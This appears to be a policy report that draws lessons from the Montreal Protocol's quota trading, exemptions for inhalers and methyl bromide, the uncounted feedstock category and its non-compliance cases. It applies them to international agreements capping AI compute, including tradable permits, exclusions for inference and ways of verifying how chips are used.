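Some transfers under a compute agreement would be nearly as harmless. If a chip company moved production from Taiwan to Arizona, the United States would need some of Taiwan's production quota. As long as the same customers received the chips, the move would not change any country's stock of compute. The United States would still gain an advantage, because the country with the factories could build up compute fastest if the agreement collapsed.

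A trade in installed capacity, however, can harm a country that takes no part in it. Suppose an agreement caps the world at 100 units of compute, of which country A holds 60, B 30 and C 10, and C sells 8 units to A. The total is still 100, but A now has 68 units, B 30 and C 2. A's lead over B has grown from 30 units to 38, along with whatever economic and military advantage the compute provides.

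B could try to buy C's 8 units itself, which would cut A's lead to 22, 16 units less than if A bought them. Both countries would therefore have a reason to bid even if neither had any use for the chips, and C could charge far more than its quota was worth for ordinary computing.

Trading could also undo an agreed balance. If the United States and China each held 41 per cent of the world's compute, other countries would have 18 per cent. American companies could raise the United States' share to 50 per cent by buying half of that. A Chinese government that had bargained for parity would presumably insist on limits to trading before it signed.

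European negotiators faced a similar problem with sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, because where the gas is emitted affects which countries it falls on. The Oslo Protocol of 1994 allowed its members to trade their emission limits once they had agreed on rules, and Mullins recounts that they then spent years on rules to protect third countries. A draft required every member to approve each trade and capped the extra acid that a trade could deposit on a third country, but the negotiators had left the percentage blank. By 1997 nobody had traded anything, and the protocol was not yet in force. Mullins was asking what these schemes meant for greenhouse gases, for which the location of emissions doesn't matter. The comparison with compute is an inference, but compute seems closer to sulphur than to CFCs in how much location matters.

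### Proposals for tradable compute permits

Under Plan A, governments would enforce their caps on compute and robot production by selling permits to companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan's description, in which permits are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded". Each government would pay the revenue to its citizens.

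According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the plan's American cap for 2032 includes 80 million robots, a robot permit costs about $200,000, and each citizen receives $45,000 that year. At that price, permits for all 80 million robots would cost companies about $16 trillion, slightly more than the cost of giving 340 million people $45,000 each.

Growiec and colleagues consider the scheme equivalent to a tax on robots and compute that funds a basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies pay before they build. But they point out that the same small group would still own the machines.

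A permit market with no limit on purchases could work against another of the plan's aims, since the richest company could outbid the others for most of its country's permits. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI "terrible" and wants many companies in many countries to reach the frontier.

The passages on permits that Growiec and colleagues quote mention trade between companies, but not one country selling its cap to another. If permits cannot cross borders, A can't buy C's 8 units, and the balance between countries depends entirely on how the governments divide the caps at the start. According to the review, this division will probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. China leads in robots, so a per-person limit would reduce its lead, while the United States would object to caps based on existing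 numbers. For compute, where America leads, the two governments would probably swap arguments. They might then want to exchange robot permits for compute permits, but the Montreal Protocol does not allow similar exchanges between its groups of chemicals.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes capping training compute instead of chip production. A regulator would decide which training runs are "high-stakes" and limit their total compute in a given period. AI developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards, and the rating would set how many permits the developer needs per unit of compute. Some of the auction revenue could pay for auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them.

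Suppose the regulator issues permits for 10²⁷ FLOP. If every developer has strong safeguards and needs permits for only half the compute it uses, developers can use 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. If every developer is rated risky and needs permits for one and a half times the compute it uses, they can use about 0.67 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The weighting gives developers a good reason to spend money on safety, but it also means that the cap doesn't fix total compute. The Montreal Protocol assigns weights to chemicals, not producers, so a tonne of CFC-12 counts the same whoever makes it.

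Christoph's weights might make some trades safer, because the same permit allows a careless developer less compute than a careful one. But they would not stop a careful developer from buying nearly all the permits. Christoph does not divide the cap between countries, and concedes that developers might split training runs to stay below the threshold and that monitoring could become government surveillance of private innovation.

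*AI Cap-and-Trade*, a January 2026 paper by Bornstein and Bedi, proposes giving free yearly allowances to companies that use more than a set amount of compute. The allowances would cover the electricity used to run finished models, and companies could sell any they don't need or save them for later years. Training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi think capping it would be unrealistic and would harm research.

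Each company's allowance is the number of operations it performs, multiplied by a benchmark for power per operation and by an adjustment factor that the government can set above or below 1. For example, a company that performs 100 units of work receives 100 allowances if the benchmark and the adjustment factor are both 1. If its chips use only 0.8 units of power per unit of work, it needs 80 allowances and can sell the other 20.

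Bornstein and Bedi prove that trading reduces computation in a simple model. A company that performs *x* operations has a utility of −*x*⁻ᵏ − *ax*, where *a* is the cost of an operation and a higher *k* means performance improves faster with more computing. Its best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). When each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for *b*, its best choice falls to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). With *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the company cuts its operations from 1 to 0.5.

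The proof treats each company's allowance as fixed and covers only one year. But under the scheme, a company that performs more operations qualifies for more allowances, which weakens its reason to cut back. The total can also grow with demand, so the scheme is not a compute budget, although it does reward companies for using less power per operation.

### Limits on who can buy and sell

None of these three designs resembles trade in national compute ceilings, so the safeguards described below for such trade are inferences from older trading schemes.

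The restriction that the ozone parties dropped in 1990 might suit compute better than the rule that replaced it. If no large holder could exceed its original share by more than 10 per cent, A could go from 60 units to at most 66. If the agreement also exempted small holders, as the 1987 text did, B and C could buy freely, and quota would tend to move away from the leader. The limit would have to include compute that A's companies rent abroad, because otherwise they could rent C's chips instead of buying its quota.

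According to Mullins, Singapore auctioned half of its permits for ozone-depleting substances and allocated the rest, giving no company more than it had consumed the year before. But companies could trade their permits afterwards. If a compute agreement checked holdings only at the auction, a rich company could get around the limit by buying permits from others later.

Another approach is to make buying more expensive for the leader. Analysts of sulphur trading proposed "exchange rates" between places to reflect the different damage that a tonne did in each. With compute, A might receive only half a unit for every unit it bought. C's sale of 8 would then bring A to 64 and reduce the world's total to 96. A's lead over B would still grow from 30 to 34, so the exchange rate would slow the concentration of compute without preventing it.

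The American rule on unused quota would be important because many countries would have ceilings well above what they use. Suppose C has a quota of 10 units of chips but uses only 3, and the world uses 93 of the 100 units allowed. If C sells 8 units of its quota to A, C has to retire one unit of chips, but A can install 8 new ones, so world use rises to 100. Under the United States Code's test of actual production, C could sell no more than the 3 units it was using.

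Poorer countries would dislike that test, because income from selling unused quota would be one of the main attractions of dividing quotas equally or by population. A common fund could buy and cancel the unused quota, which would pay C without adding to A's compute, but the large holders would probably have to finance the fund.

The agreement could also limit sales to fixed periods. Transfers under Article 2(5) already work this way, and a factory that loses its borrowed quota makes less the next year. But if A borrowed C's right to manufacture chips for a year, it would still have the chips long after the right expired. If it borrowed capacity instead, it would have to switch off 8 units at the end of the year, and inspectors would have to confirm that it had. Countries also shouldn't be able to save unused allowances, although Bornstein and Bedi's scheme would let companies do so. A country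 that saved an annual training budget of 10²⁶ FLOP for five years could use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on one model. The ozone treaty doesn't let countries carry unused quota forward.

Governments would still have to decide who approves a sale. The Oslo draft required the consent of every member, which for compute would let A and B block each other's purchases. The Montreal Protocol requires only a notice to the Secretariat, which for years received none. A workable rule might allow sales to smaller holders after a notice, but require the other parties' approval before the largest holder installs anything it has bought.

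## Exempted and uncounted uses

The Montreal Protocol's ceilings on CFCs have reached zero, but factories still make CFCs. Exemptions, which the parties grant for a fixed amount and a limited time, cover very little of this production. Nearly all of it becomes feedstock for other chemicals and stays outside the quotas permanently. The quotas also exclude methyl bromide used to kill pests in traded goods.

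### How a country gets an exemption

In 1992 the parties agreed on a test for "essential" uses, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. A use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including cultural and intellectual life. It must also have no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may make or import the chemical only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and leaks, and existing and recycled stocks cannot supply enough.

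The procedure has three steps:

1. A government nominates the use at least nine months before the parties' meeting, or six months for halons.
2. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the parties' standing body of experts, recommends whether to accept it. The panel considers how much the country needs and for how long, whether anyone has stocks to spare, and what would make substitutes available sooner. It reports at least three months before the meeting.
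3. The parties decide, and set an amount for each country.

The panel also has to identify uses that once qualified but no longer should. Developing countries do not need exemptions until their own phase-out dates arrive.

### Asthma inhalers

Most essential-use exemptions were for inhalers, which used CFCs to propel a dose of medicine into the lungs. Makers used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year for some 500 million inhalers, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998). That is about 20 grams per inhaler. The exemption harmed the ozone layer. A British minister, in a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 21 November 1997 vol 301 c345W* (1997), assumed that all the CFCs in inhalers would eventually reach the air.

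The parties exempted only some inhalers. The FDA, the American drug regulator, noted that they had granted no exemption for nasal steroid inhalers that used CFCs, because patients had alternatives.

The parties also attached conditions to essential-use exemptions, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) collects. A manufacturer could hold no more than a year's supply of CFCs. It had to show that it was working on alternatives, alone or with other companies, and teaching doctors and patients about them. The parties asked health authorities to speed up their review of CFC-free products. They also set a 2005 deadline for developed countries to submit plans for phasing out CFC inhalers that contained only salbutamol, a common asthma drug. A country that missed it would get no more CFCs for essential uses.

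The table gives the amounts that the parties allowed in selected years, from the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*.

| Year | CFCs, tonnes | All chemicals, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | 14,281 |
| 2000 | 8,367 | 8,515 |
| 2004 | 7,720 | 7,720 |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 3,321 |
| 2009 | 682 | 682 |
| 2010 | 2,488 | 2,488 |
| 2015 | 258 | 338 |
| 2018 | 0 | 65 |

Even the 1996 total was less than 1 per cent of world production when the treaty opened for signature. The jump in 2010 coincides with the deadline for developing countries to phase out CFCs, when their inhaler makers first needed exemptions.

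TEAP (2009) had forecast the jump, estimating that inhaler makers would need about 2,300 tonnes of CFCs in 2010 and about 6,000 tonnes in all until they stopped using them. The parties allowed 6,145 tonnes from 2010 to 2015, the last year of CFC exemptions. Some of that was for other purposes, such as a solvent for the Russian aerospace industry, which the Ozone Secretariat lists among the decisions of 2012. The forecast was still close, which suggests that TEAP's experts understood the industry well enough to judge its requests.

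### Laboratories

Laboratories use small amounts of many controlled substances, for instance as reference samples. A separate nomination for each would take a lot of work for little benefit, so the parties gave laboratory uses a standing exemption. It now runs indefinitely and covers every controlled substance except HFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Countries still report what their laboratories use, and the parties have removed some uses from the exemption.

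The amounts used in laboratories are small. Japan reported 7.9 ODP-tonnes of carbon tetrachloride for this use in 2025, when its limit was zero, compared with a baseline of nearly 75,000.

### Methyl bromide on farms

Growers used methyl bromide gas to kill pests in soil, and millers used it to fumigate flour mills. Developed countries had to stop making and importing it by 2005, except for "critical" uses. According to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a country had to determine that going without the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and that its growers had no feasible alternative suited to their crops and circumstances. This test was looser than the one for essential uses because a threat to profits could be enough, without any threat to health or safety.

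In the United States, users applied to the EPA every year. The government reviewed the applications and took its request to the parties. After the parties decided, the EPA wrote a rule allowing production. Each round took up to three years, according to the EPA.

The parties set amounts for narrowly defined uses. For 2006, the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) lists 35 kilograms for electronic equipment in Belgium, 180 kilograms for Belgian chicory and 59 kilograms for churches, monuments and ships' quarters. American amounts were much larger. A list the parties agreed in July 2005, also published by the Ozone Secretariat, includes 41 tonnes for dry-cured ham and 437 tonnes for field-grown peppers.

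These requests caused a long dispute. *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Morrissey, 2006), a report to the US Congress, said that American farm businesses wanted exemptions, while some other parties and environmental groups resisted them. PANNA, an anti-pesticide group, quoted the environmental lawyer David Doniger, who said that the American request for 2005 did not separate critical users from the rest. By his figures, all American users together had used 15 per cent less in 2003 than the supposedly critical ones were to use in 2005. Doniger was not a neutral observer, because his organisation had sued the EPA over the exemptions. But if he was right, the looser test let a government nominate almost every user.

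In 2004 the parties compromised by setting separate caps on use and production, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. For example, if a country's growers may use 100 tonnes and its dealers hold 30 tonnes in stock, the parties can limit new production to 70 tonnes.

By 2025 only one critical-use exemption remained, for strawberry runners (young plants used to start new fields) in Canada. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/15* allowed Canada 3.857 tonnes for 2024, and its *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed 2.85 tonnes for 2025, each minus any available stocks. The American allowance for peppers in the 2005 list was about 150 times Canada's 2025 amount. Canada has submitted its accounting report for 2025 and promised not to ask for an exemption for 2026. In November 2026 the parties cut the methyl bromide committee's regular reporting to once every two years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

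### What the treaty never counts

According to the Ozone Secretariat, twenty parties used about 2.2 million tonnes of controlled substances as feedstock in 2024. That is more than the 1.8 million tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals the world was making in the late 1980s, although the mix of chemicals is different.

The treaty has officially phased out some of these chemicals. Six parties made 179,000 tonnes of CFCs in 2024, fourteen years after the last phase-out deadline, and used all but about 50 tonnes as feedstock. Total production of phased-out substances was almost 596,000 tonnes, 93 per cent of it for feedstock.

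Leaving feedstock out makes sense. When a factory turns HCFC-22 into Teflon, the HCFC-22 is destroyed and cannot harm the ozone layer. As long as none of the gas escapes, limiting this use would restrict the supply of Teflon without protecting the ozone layer.

Some feedstock does escape, though, and even a small leak rate matters when the total is so large. If 1 per cent of the 551,000 tonnes of phased-out chemicals that countries made for their own feedstock use in 2024 had leaked, about 5,500 tonnes would have reached the air, more than the parties have allowed for essential uses in any year since 2004. The 1 per cent is an illustration, and actual losses vary by chemical and factory.

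Making feedstock can also create other pollutants. Factories that make HCFC-22 produce HFC-23 even if they turn all the HCFC-22 into Teflon. In November 2026, HFC-23 emissions were still higher than countries had reported, and the parties encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily.

The parties have discussed feedstock for years without limiting it. They adopted a decision on it in 2012. TEAP (2024) reported to them on feedstock uses and, separately, on carbon tetrachloride emissions. The Ozone Secretariat's summary of the November 2026 meeting mentions no decision on feedstock.

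The parties already have a model for limiting leaks without limiting use. Some factories use a controlled substance as a "process agent", which helps a chemical reaction without being turned into the product. The quotas treat these uses much like feedstock, but the four parties that still report them have caps on both how much their factories add each year and how much may escape. The European Union may add 921 tonnes and emit 15, or less than 2 per cent, while China may add 1,103 tonnes and emit 313, or 28 per cent. A similar cap on feedstock emissions would let the Teflon industry grow as long as it kept its leaks down.

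### The same gas under two rules

The other large exclusion is for methyl bromide used in quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation, which does not count towards any limit. Many countries require exporters to fumigate goods such as timber and grain, and the exclusion exists to keep out pests and keep trade moving. Feedstock is excluded because it is used up, but fumigators usually release the gas afterwards, so that reason does not apply here.

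In 2024, 39 parties used about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in this way, roughly 2,000 times what Canada received for its strawberry runners that year. The gas does the same damage in both cases. Canada applies both rules. In 2025 its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting but kept it for purposes such as quarantine, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025), a Farms.com article.

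Because the exclusion depends on the purpose, a country's record can change completely when it corrects a form. Sri Lanka first reported consuming 34 ODP-tonnes of methyl bromide in 2024, eight times its baseline, when its limit was zero. It then confirmed that the gas was for quarantine and pre-shipment, and its counted consumption became zero. There is no sign that Sri Lanka did anything wrong.

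Exempted uses have shrunk to almost nothing, while uncounted uses remain large. Annual review probably explains part of the difference. An exemption ended unless a government asked again and persuaded the experts that users still had no alternative, whereas nobody has to justify using a chemical as feedstock. But better substitutes also appeared for exempted uses. By 1998, European patients could increasingly choose inhalers that used dry powder or HFCs, and without those products the parties could hardly have stopped supplying CFCs to people with asthma. The parties may also have chosen not to count the uses they expected to be hardest to replace. Methyl bromide offers the fairest comparison because the same chemical has both exempted and uncounted uses, but a farmer can change crops, while an exporter has to meet the importing country's rules.

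### Inference as an uncounted use

Inference is the use that governments would be most likely to leave out of an agreement on compute budgets. Businesses and the public depend on it, and it does not by itself create a more capable model. Scher and colleagues would permit inference on existing models, though they do not compare it with feedstock.

The comparison fails because a chip, unlike a chemical feedstock, can be switched to another use for as long as it works. Once a factory has turned a tonne of HCFC-22 into Teflon, nobody can turn it back into a refrigerant, but a chip used to answer questions today can be used to train a model tomorrow.

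Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents, of which 400,000 train models and count towards its budget, while 600,000 run models and do not count. If the country switched the 600,000 to training at full speed, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. If the budget instead held training at 400,000 chips and the uncounted chips doubled every year, the country would have 4.8 million uncounted chips after three years, twelve times the number the budget covered.

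A limit on installed capacity would avoid this problem because every chip would count toward it, whatever its use. But it would also ration ordinary services along with training. Governments unwilling to ration those services would have to find a way to keep inference chips from being used for training.

One option is to slow the connections between groups of chips, because training on many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data constantly, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see anyone's code.

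The limit's usefulness depends on the size of the training run that governments want to prevent. A group of 128 H100s at full speed would take about 25 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, too long to train a model on the scale of the largest ones. But it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, and Scher and colleagues would ban training at that level. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of training across distant chips could weaken such limits.

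Another option is to make operators account for their chips' time. An operator would keep a register of its work, and inspectors would rerun samples of that work to check it. The operator would also have to show that the unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 280,000 of them at full speed, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the hours to rule out one such run. To rerun the samples, they would also need a computer that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

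Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The Montreal Protocol has no such rule for feedstock, so a data centre owner would have a much stronger reason to cooperate than a chemical company does.

### When inference does the damage

All of these methods assume that inference is safe unless it is disguised training. That assumption has weakened. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. A country could therefore use uncounted inference to find better training methods.

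*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that if chips run a model capable of forbidden research, inspectors must make sure nobody is using it for that purpose. This is harder than telling inference from training, because inspectors would have to know what the model is working on. Inference also needs relatively few chips, so monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant group of chips.

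Excluding all inference from compute budgets would be riskier than the feedstock exclusion has been. An agreement could exclude ordinary inference but count the hours of inference used for AI research, much as the caps on process agents limit the harmful part of an otherwise permitted use. This would depend on companies labeling the work honestly, because a model that helps write software for a bank can do the same for an AI laboratory.

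### A medical research project

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model that predicts which patients will respond to a cancer drug. Training the model would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit Scher and colleagues proposed. An agreement could allow the project either by exempting all medical research from the limit or by granting this project a fixed amount of compute.

A blanket exclusion for medical work would be quick and spare the hospitals a long application. But it would set no limit on the size or number of projects, and it would give every developer a reason to call its work medical. A company could train a general model with 10²⁶ FLOP, add many patient records to the training data, and claim the exclusion. Inspectors would then have to argue about the purpose of a model that can do many things, which is harder than a quarantine officer's task of checking whether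 a ship's cargo is timber.

Under a grant modelled on Decision IV/25, the hospitals' government would nominate the project. Experts would ask whether an existing model could do the job, a smaller run would be enough, or the hospitals could use compute that was already allowed but idle. If they approved, the grant might cover 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 named H100s, which would take about four months at half the chips' top speed. The hospitals would then report how much they had used and lose the right to the rest.

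Scher and colleagues propose something between exempted and uncounted uses. Their technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, including some supervised uses above the training ban's threshold. Either the United States or China could veto any exception. The parties to the Montreal Protocol decided on exemptions together after hearing from their experts, so a single rival had less power to block a request.

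The ozone timetable, with nine months between a nomination and a decision, would be far too slow for compute. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the capacity the world adds would double in that time. A standing panel that decided within weeks could not examine every project as closely as the ozone parties examined Belgian chicory, so small projects would need a general exemption like the one for laboratories. The draft by Scher and colleagues similarly requires no approval for training below 10²² FLOP.

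Annual review might shrink these grants, as it did for inhalers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the hospitals' requirement would fall from 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and less than 6 × 10²³ after two, which is under the limit, so they would no longer need an exemption. But if the panel renewed the original amount, the same grant would be enough for a more capable model every year.

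The parties also fixed the total for one exemption in advance. Developing countries must stop using HCFCs in 2030, but under UNEP's text of Article 5 each may use a small amount until 2040. This may average no more than 2.5 per cent of the country's baseline a year over the decade, and may be used only for servicing existing cooling and fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns. A country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes could therefore use up to 250 tonnes over the ten years, with more in some years than in others.

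A compute agreement could reserve a similar share for research. If the world's yearly training budget were 10²⁷ FLOP, 2.5 per cent would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for five projects the size of the hospitals' project. The panel would then have to choose among applicants instead of raising the total each time an applicant made a good case.

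## Reporting, trade restrictions and the handling of breaches

The Montreal Protocol's quotas and exemptions depend on figures that governments report about their own countries. The treaty has no inspectors. Governments license trade in the chemicals, report each year, and answer to the other parties if they exceed a limit.

### One country's figures for 2024

Most developing countries had their first ceiling on HFCs in 2024. Zambia's was 699,513 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, enough for about 489 tonnes of HFC-134a if the country bought no other HFC.

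Zambia's own officials are the first to check its imports and exports. Article 4B requires each government to license trade in controlled substances, so an importer needs permission before a shipment arrives. A government that adds up the amounts it has licensed can refuse new licences when it reaches its ceiling. The parties agreed on this system only in 1997, ten years after the treaty, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). They now credit it with much of their success. By November 2025, 162 of the 169 countries that had ratified the HFC limits were licensing HFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). San Marino had accepted the limits in 2020 but still had not reported a licensing system.

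Under Article 7, the government then reports the year's totals by 30 September of the following year. The forms, which the parties approved in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12*, cover imports, exports, production, destruction, trade with non-members and factory emissions of HFC-23. Feedstock and exempted uses have their own columns. Governments enter unweighted tonnes, and the Secretariat applies the weights and calculates production and consumption.

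Trade figures give the Secretariat a partial check, because a tonne that one country exports should appear among another's imports. For 2024, countries reported 642,927 tonnes of exports and 607,251 tonnes of imports, a gap of about 5.5 per cent. Goods at sea on 31 December could explain some of that gap. According to the Ozone Secretariat, exporters named the destination of 99 per cent of their exports, but importers named the source of only 72 per cent of their imports. In May 2026 the Secretariat sent 161 importing countries the totals that exporters had reported sending them. It can ask a government about a mismatch, but nobody can carry out an inspection in the country unless the government invites them.

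Zambia reported 857,857 tonnes for 2024, 23 per cent over its ceiling. When the Secretariat finds an excess, it asks for an explanation and passes unresolved cases to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that meets twice a year. The committee makes a recommendation, and all the parties decide at their annual meeting. In November 2025, 22 months after the start of the reporting year, the parties found Zambia in breach and gave it until 31 March 2026 to explain and, if appropriate, submit a plan for getting back under the ceiling.

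Politics can slow the process further. A dispute over who should fill the Eastern European seat on the committee held up the whole November 2025 meeting, according to IISD. The parties had to authorise an extra meeting in 2026 just to settle the committee's membership.

### From help to suspension

The parties' agreed list of responses to a breach has three items, none of which is a fine. Item A is help, such as money, technical advice or assistance with collecting data. Item B is a caution. Item C is the suspension of specific rights under the treaty, which can include trade in the chemicals, transfers of production and access to the Multilateral Fund.

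Most cases lead to a plan of action that sets a target for each year. As long as a country meets its targets, the parties treat it as a member in good standing and it can keep receiving aid. Libya submitted a plan for its HCFCs in 2015, and the parties closed the case ten years later because the country had done what it promised.

The parties can be very patient with a country in breach. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines consumed 82 per cent more HFCs in 2024 than its ceiling allowed, and proposed to comply by 2035. The parties noted that this was a "prolonged timeline", asked for a revised plan and cautioned the country, but didn't cut off its aid.

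### Russia and its neighbours

Russia was the hardest early test because it had large CFC factories and no money to close them. In 1995, months before developed countries had to stop making CFCs, it told the other parties that it would miss the deadline, as would Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. Russia had inherited the Soviet Union's status as a developed country under the treaty, so it did not qualify for a later deadline or for money from the Multilateral Fund.

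The procedure allows a country to report its own coming breach, and the parties treated the announcement as such a report. In December 1995 they supported international aid for Russia on the condition that it report regularly to the Implementation Committee, and they restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the restrictions, but the other parties adopted the decision anyway.

Most of the aid came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. It helped Russian companies switch to substitutes but did not close the plants that made CFCs. In 1998 the World Bank and ten donor countries set up a separate scheme, with pledges of about $19 million, to compensate the owners for closing them. Seven plants had stopped making CFCs and halons by the end of 2000, almost five years after the deadline.

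Paying Russia worked because the plants were worth little and the government had admitted the problem. The payment would be hard to copy in a compute agreement, because $19 million buys only 475 H100s at $40,000 each, and a government that exceeds its compute budget to get ahead of a rival would probably not accept money to stop. Russia's early warning is a more useful precedent. A government is more likely to report its own breach if it expects help and extra time, so punishing every breach automatically would mean fewer were reported.

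### North Korea loses its trade rights

The parties lost patience with North Korea over eleven years. They first found it in breach in 2014, according to the list in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-compliance*. After another breach in 2019, North Korea submitted a plan to cut its HCFCs, and the parties welcomed the plan in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*.

It exceeded its 2021 production target of 24.80 ODP-tonnes by ten kilograms. In 2023 it made 24.77 ODP-tonnes when it should have made none. It also reported its 2022 and 2023 figures late, and gave no explanation or new plan despite repeated requests from the Implementation Committee.

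In November 2025 the parties moved to item C and suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other members until the country complies. The ban could hurt North Korea because it consumed about 30 ODP-tonnes more than it produced in 2024, so imports made up about 58 per cent of its supply. But the ban does not stop domestic production, which was still above its target that year. Withholding aid would have had little effect by then, because the Multilateral Fund had already paid out $23.0 million of the $23.4 million approved for the country, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

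### The record for 2024 and 2025

Nearly every government eventually reports. Of the 198 parties, 170 reported their 2024 figures by the September 2025 deadline, and all but Armenia had done so by 28 August 2026. By that date, 136 had also reported their 2025 figures, a month before the deadline.

Twelve countries first appeared to have exceeded a limit or a promised target for 2024, according to the parties' decisions and the Ozone Secretariat's August 2026 report. Five had made reporting errors: Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka and Uganda. Eritrea's original excess was 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the same as 12 kilograms of HFC-134a. Uganda's corrected figure was less than half its first. The table lists the other seven countries, along with six cases for 2025. HFCs are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and the other chemicals in ODP-tonnes.

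| Country and year | Chemical | Limit or target | Reported consumption | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, 2024 | HFCs | 399,935 | 1,773,126 | 4.4 |
| Cabo Verde, 2024 | HFCs | 38,791 | 108,546 | 2.8 |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, 2024 | HFCs | 25,280 | 45,975 | 1.8 |
| Saint Lucia, 2024 | HFCs | 83,735 | 104,747 | 1.3 |
| Zambia, 2024 | HFCs | 699,513 | 857,857 | 1.2 |
| Guinea, 2024 | HFCs | 1,798,954 | 1,836,016 | 1.02 |
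| North Korea, 2024 | HCFCs | 50.7 | 51.43 | 1.01 |
| Mali, 2025 | HFCs | 399,935 | 1,571,571 | 3.9 |
| Equatorial Guinea, 2025 | HCFCs | 2.05 | 4.63 | 2.3 |
| Samoa, 2025 | HFCs | 20,557 | 28,660 | 1.4 |
| Mongolia, 2025 | HFCs | 57,309 | 67,925 | 1.2 |
| Republic of the Congo, 2025 | HCFCs | 3.30 | 3.58 | 1.1 |
| Argentina, 2025 | Methyl bromide | 0 | 19.2 | – |

As of August 2026, all six governments with a 2025 excess had yet to explain it, as had Cabo Verde and Guinea for 2024. Some of these cases may turn out to be errors too. The parties had already agreed to put off considering Saint Lucia's case.

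The six HFC excesses for 2024 were small, totalling about 1.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or roughly 0.2 per cent of China's HFC consumption in 2023. The campaign group EIA (2025) was still "deeply concerned", because 14 of 122 countries had reported HFC consumption above their baselines. Not all 14 had broken a limit, because the count includes figures for 2023, before the freeze began for most developing countries.

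A country over its limit can also argue that the limit is wrong. Mali has asked to raise its HFC figures for 2020–22, which help set its baseline, from an average of about 80,000 tonnes to about 1.17 million. If the parties agreed and the rest of the formula stayed the same, its ceiling would rise to about 1.49 million. Mali's consumption would then have been 19 per cent over the ceiling in 2024 and 5 per cent over in 2025, instead of about four times the ceiling. In November 2025 the parties approved new baseline data for eleven countries, after the Implementation Committee reviewed their reasons. The revision doubled Nigeria's recorded average HFC consumption for the base years. It lowered Brazil's figure for 2022 by 12 per cent, so countries sometimes correct their data even when it doesn't help them.

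These records cover only what governments know and admit. The factories that secretly made CFC-11 were in nobody's annual report.

At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed stronger licensing, better data reporting and action against illegal trade. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they adopted 22 decisions on other matters but could not agree on these measures, even on extra tools that would have been optional. They will try again next year.

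### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Article 4 restricts trade with non-members. Members stopped importing CFCs from them in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993, and later stopped importing some products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. Customs officers cannot easily tell how a circuit board was cleaned, and in 1993 members decided that such a ban was not feasible.

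The trade restrictions made it harder for companies to escape the limits by moving production to a non-member, and gave countries that depended on trade a reason to join. The one exception is that members may trade with a non-member if the parties find that it complies fully with the limits and has reported its data.

Membership grew from 24 signatories in 1987 to 163 countries by 1997, according to the OECD. It is hard to tell how many joined because of the trade ban. The OECD's study warns that the trade measures cannot be treated in isolation from the rest of the treaty, and the parties created the fund for developing countries in 1990, the year the import ban began. China held out for money even though one ministry feared losing refrigerator exports. This suggests that the ban strengthened the case for joining but was not enough to persuade a country with a large market of its own.

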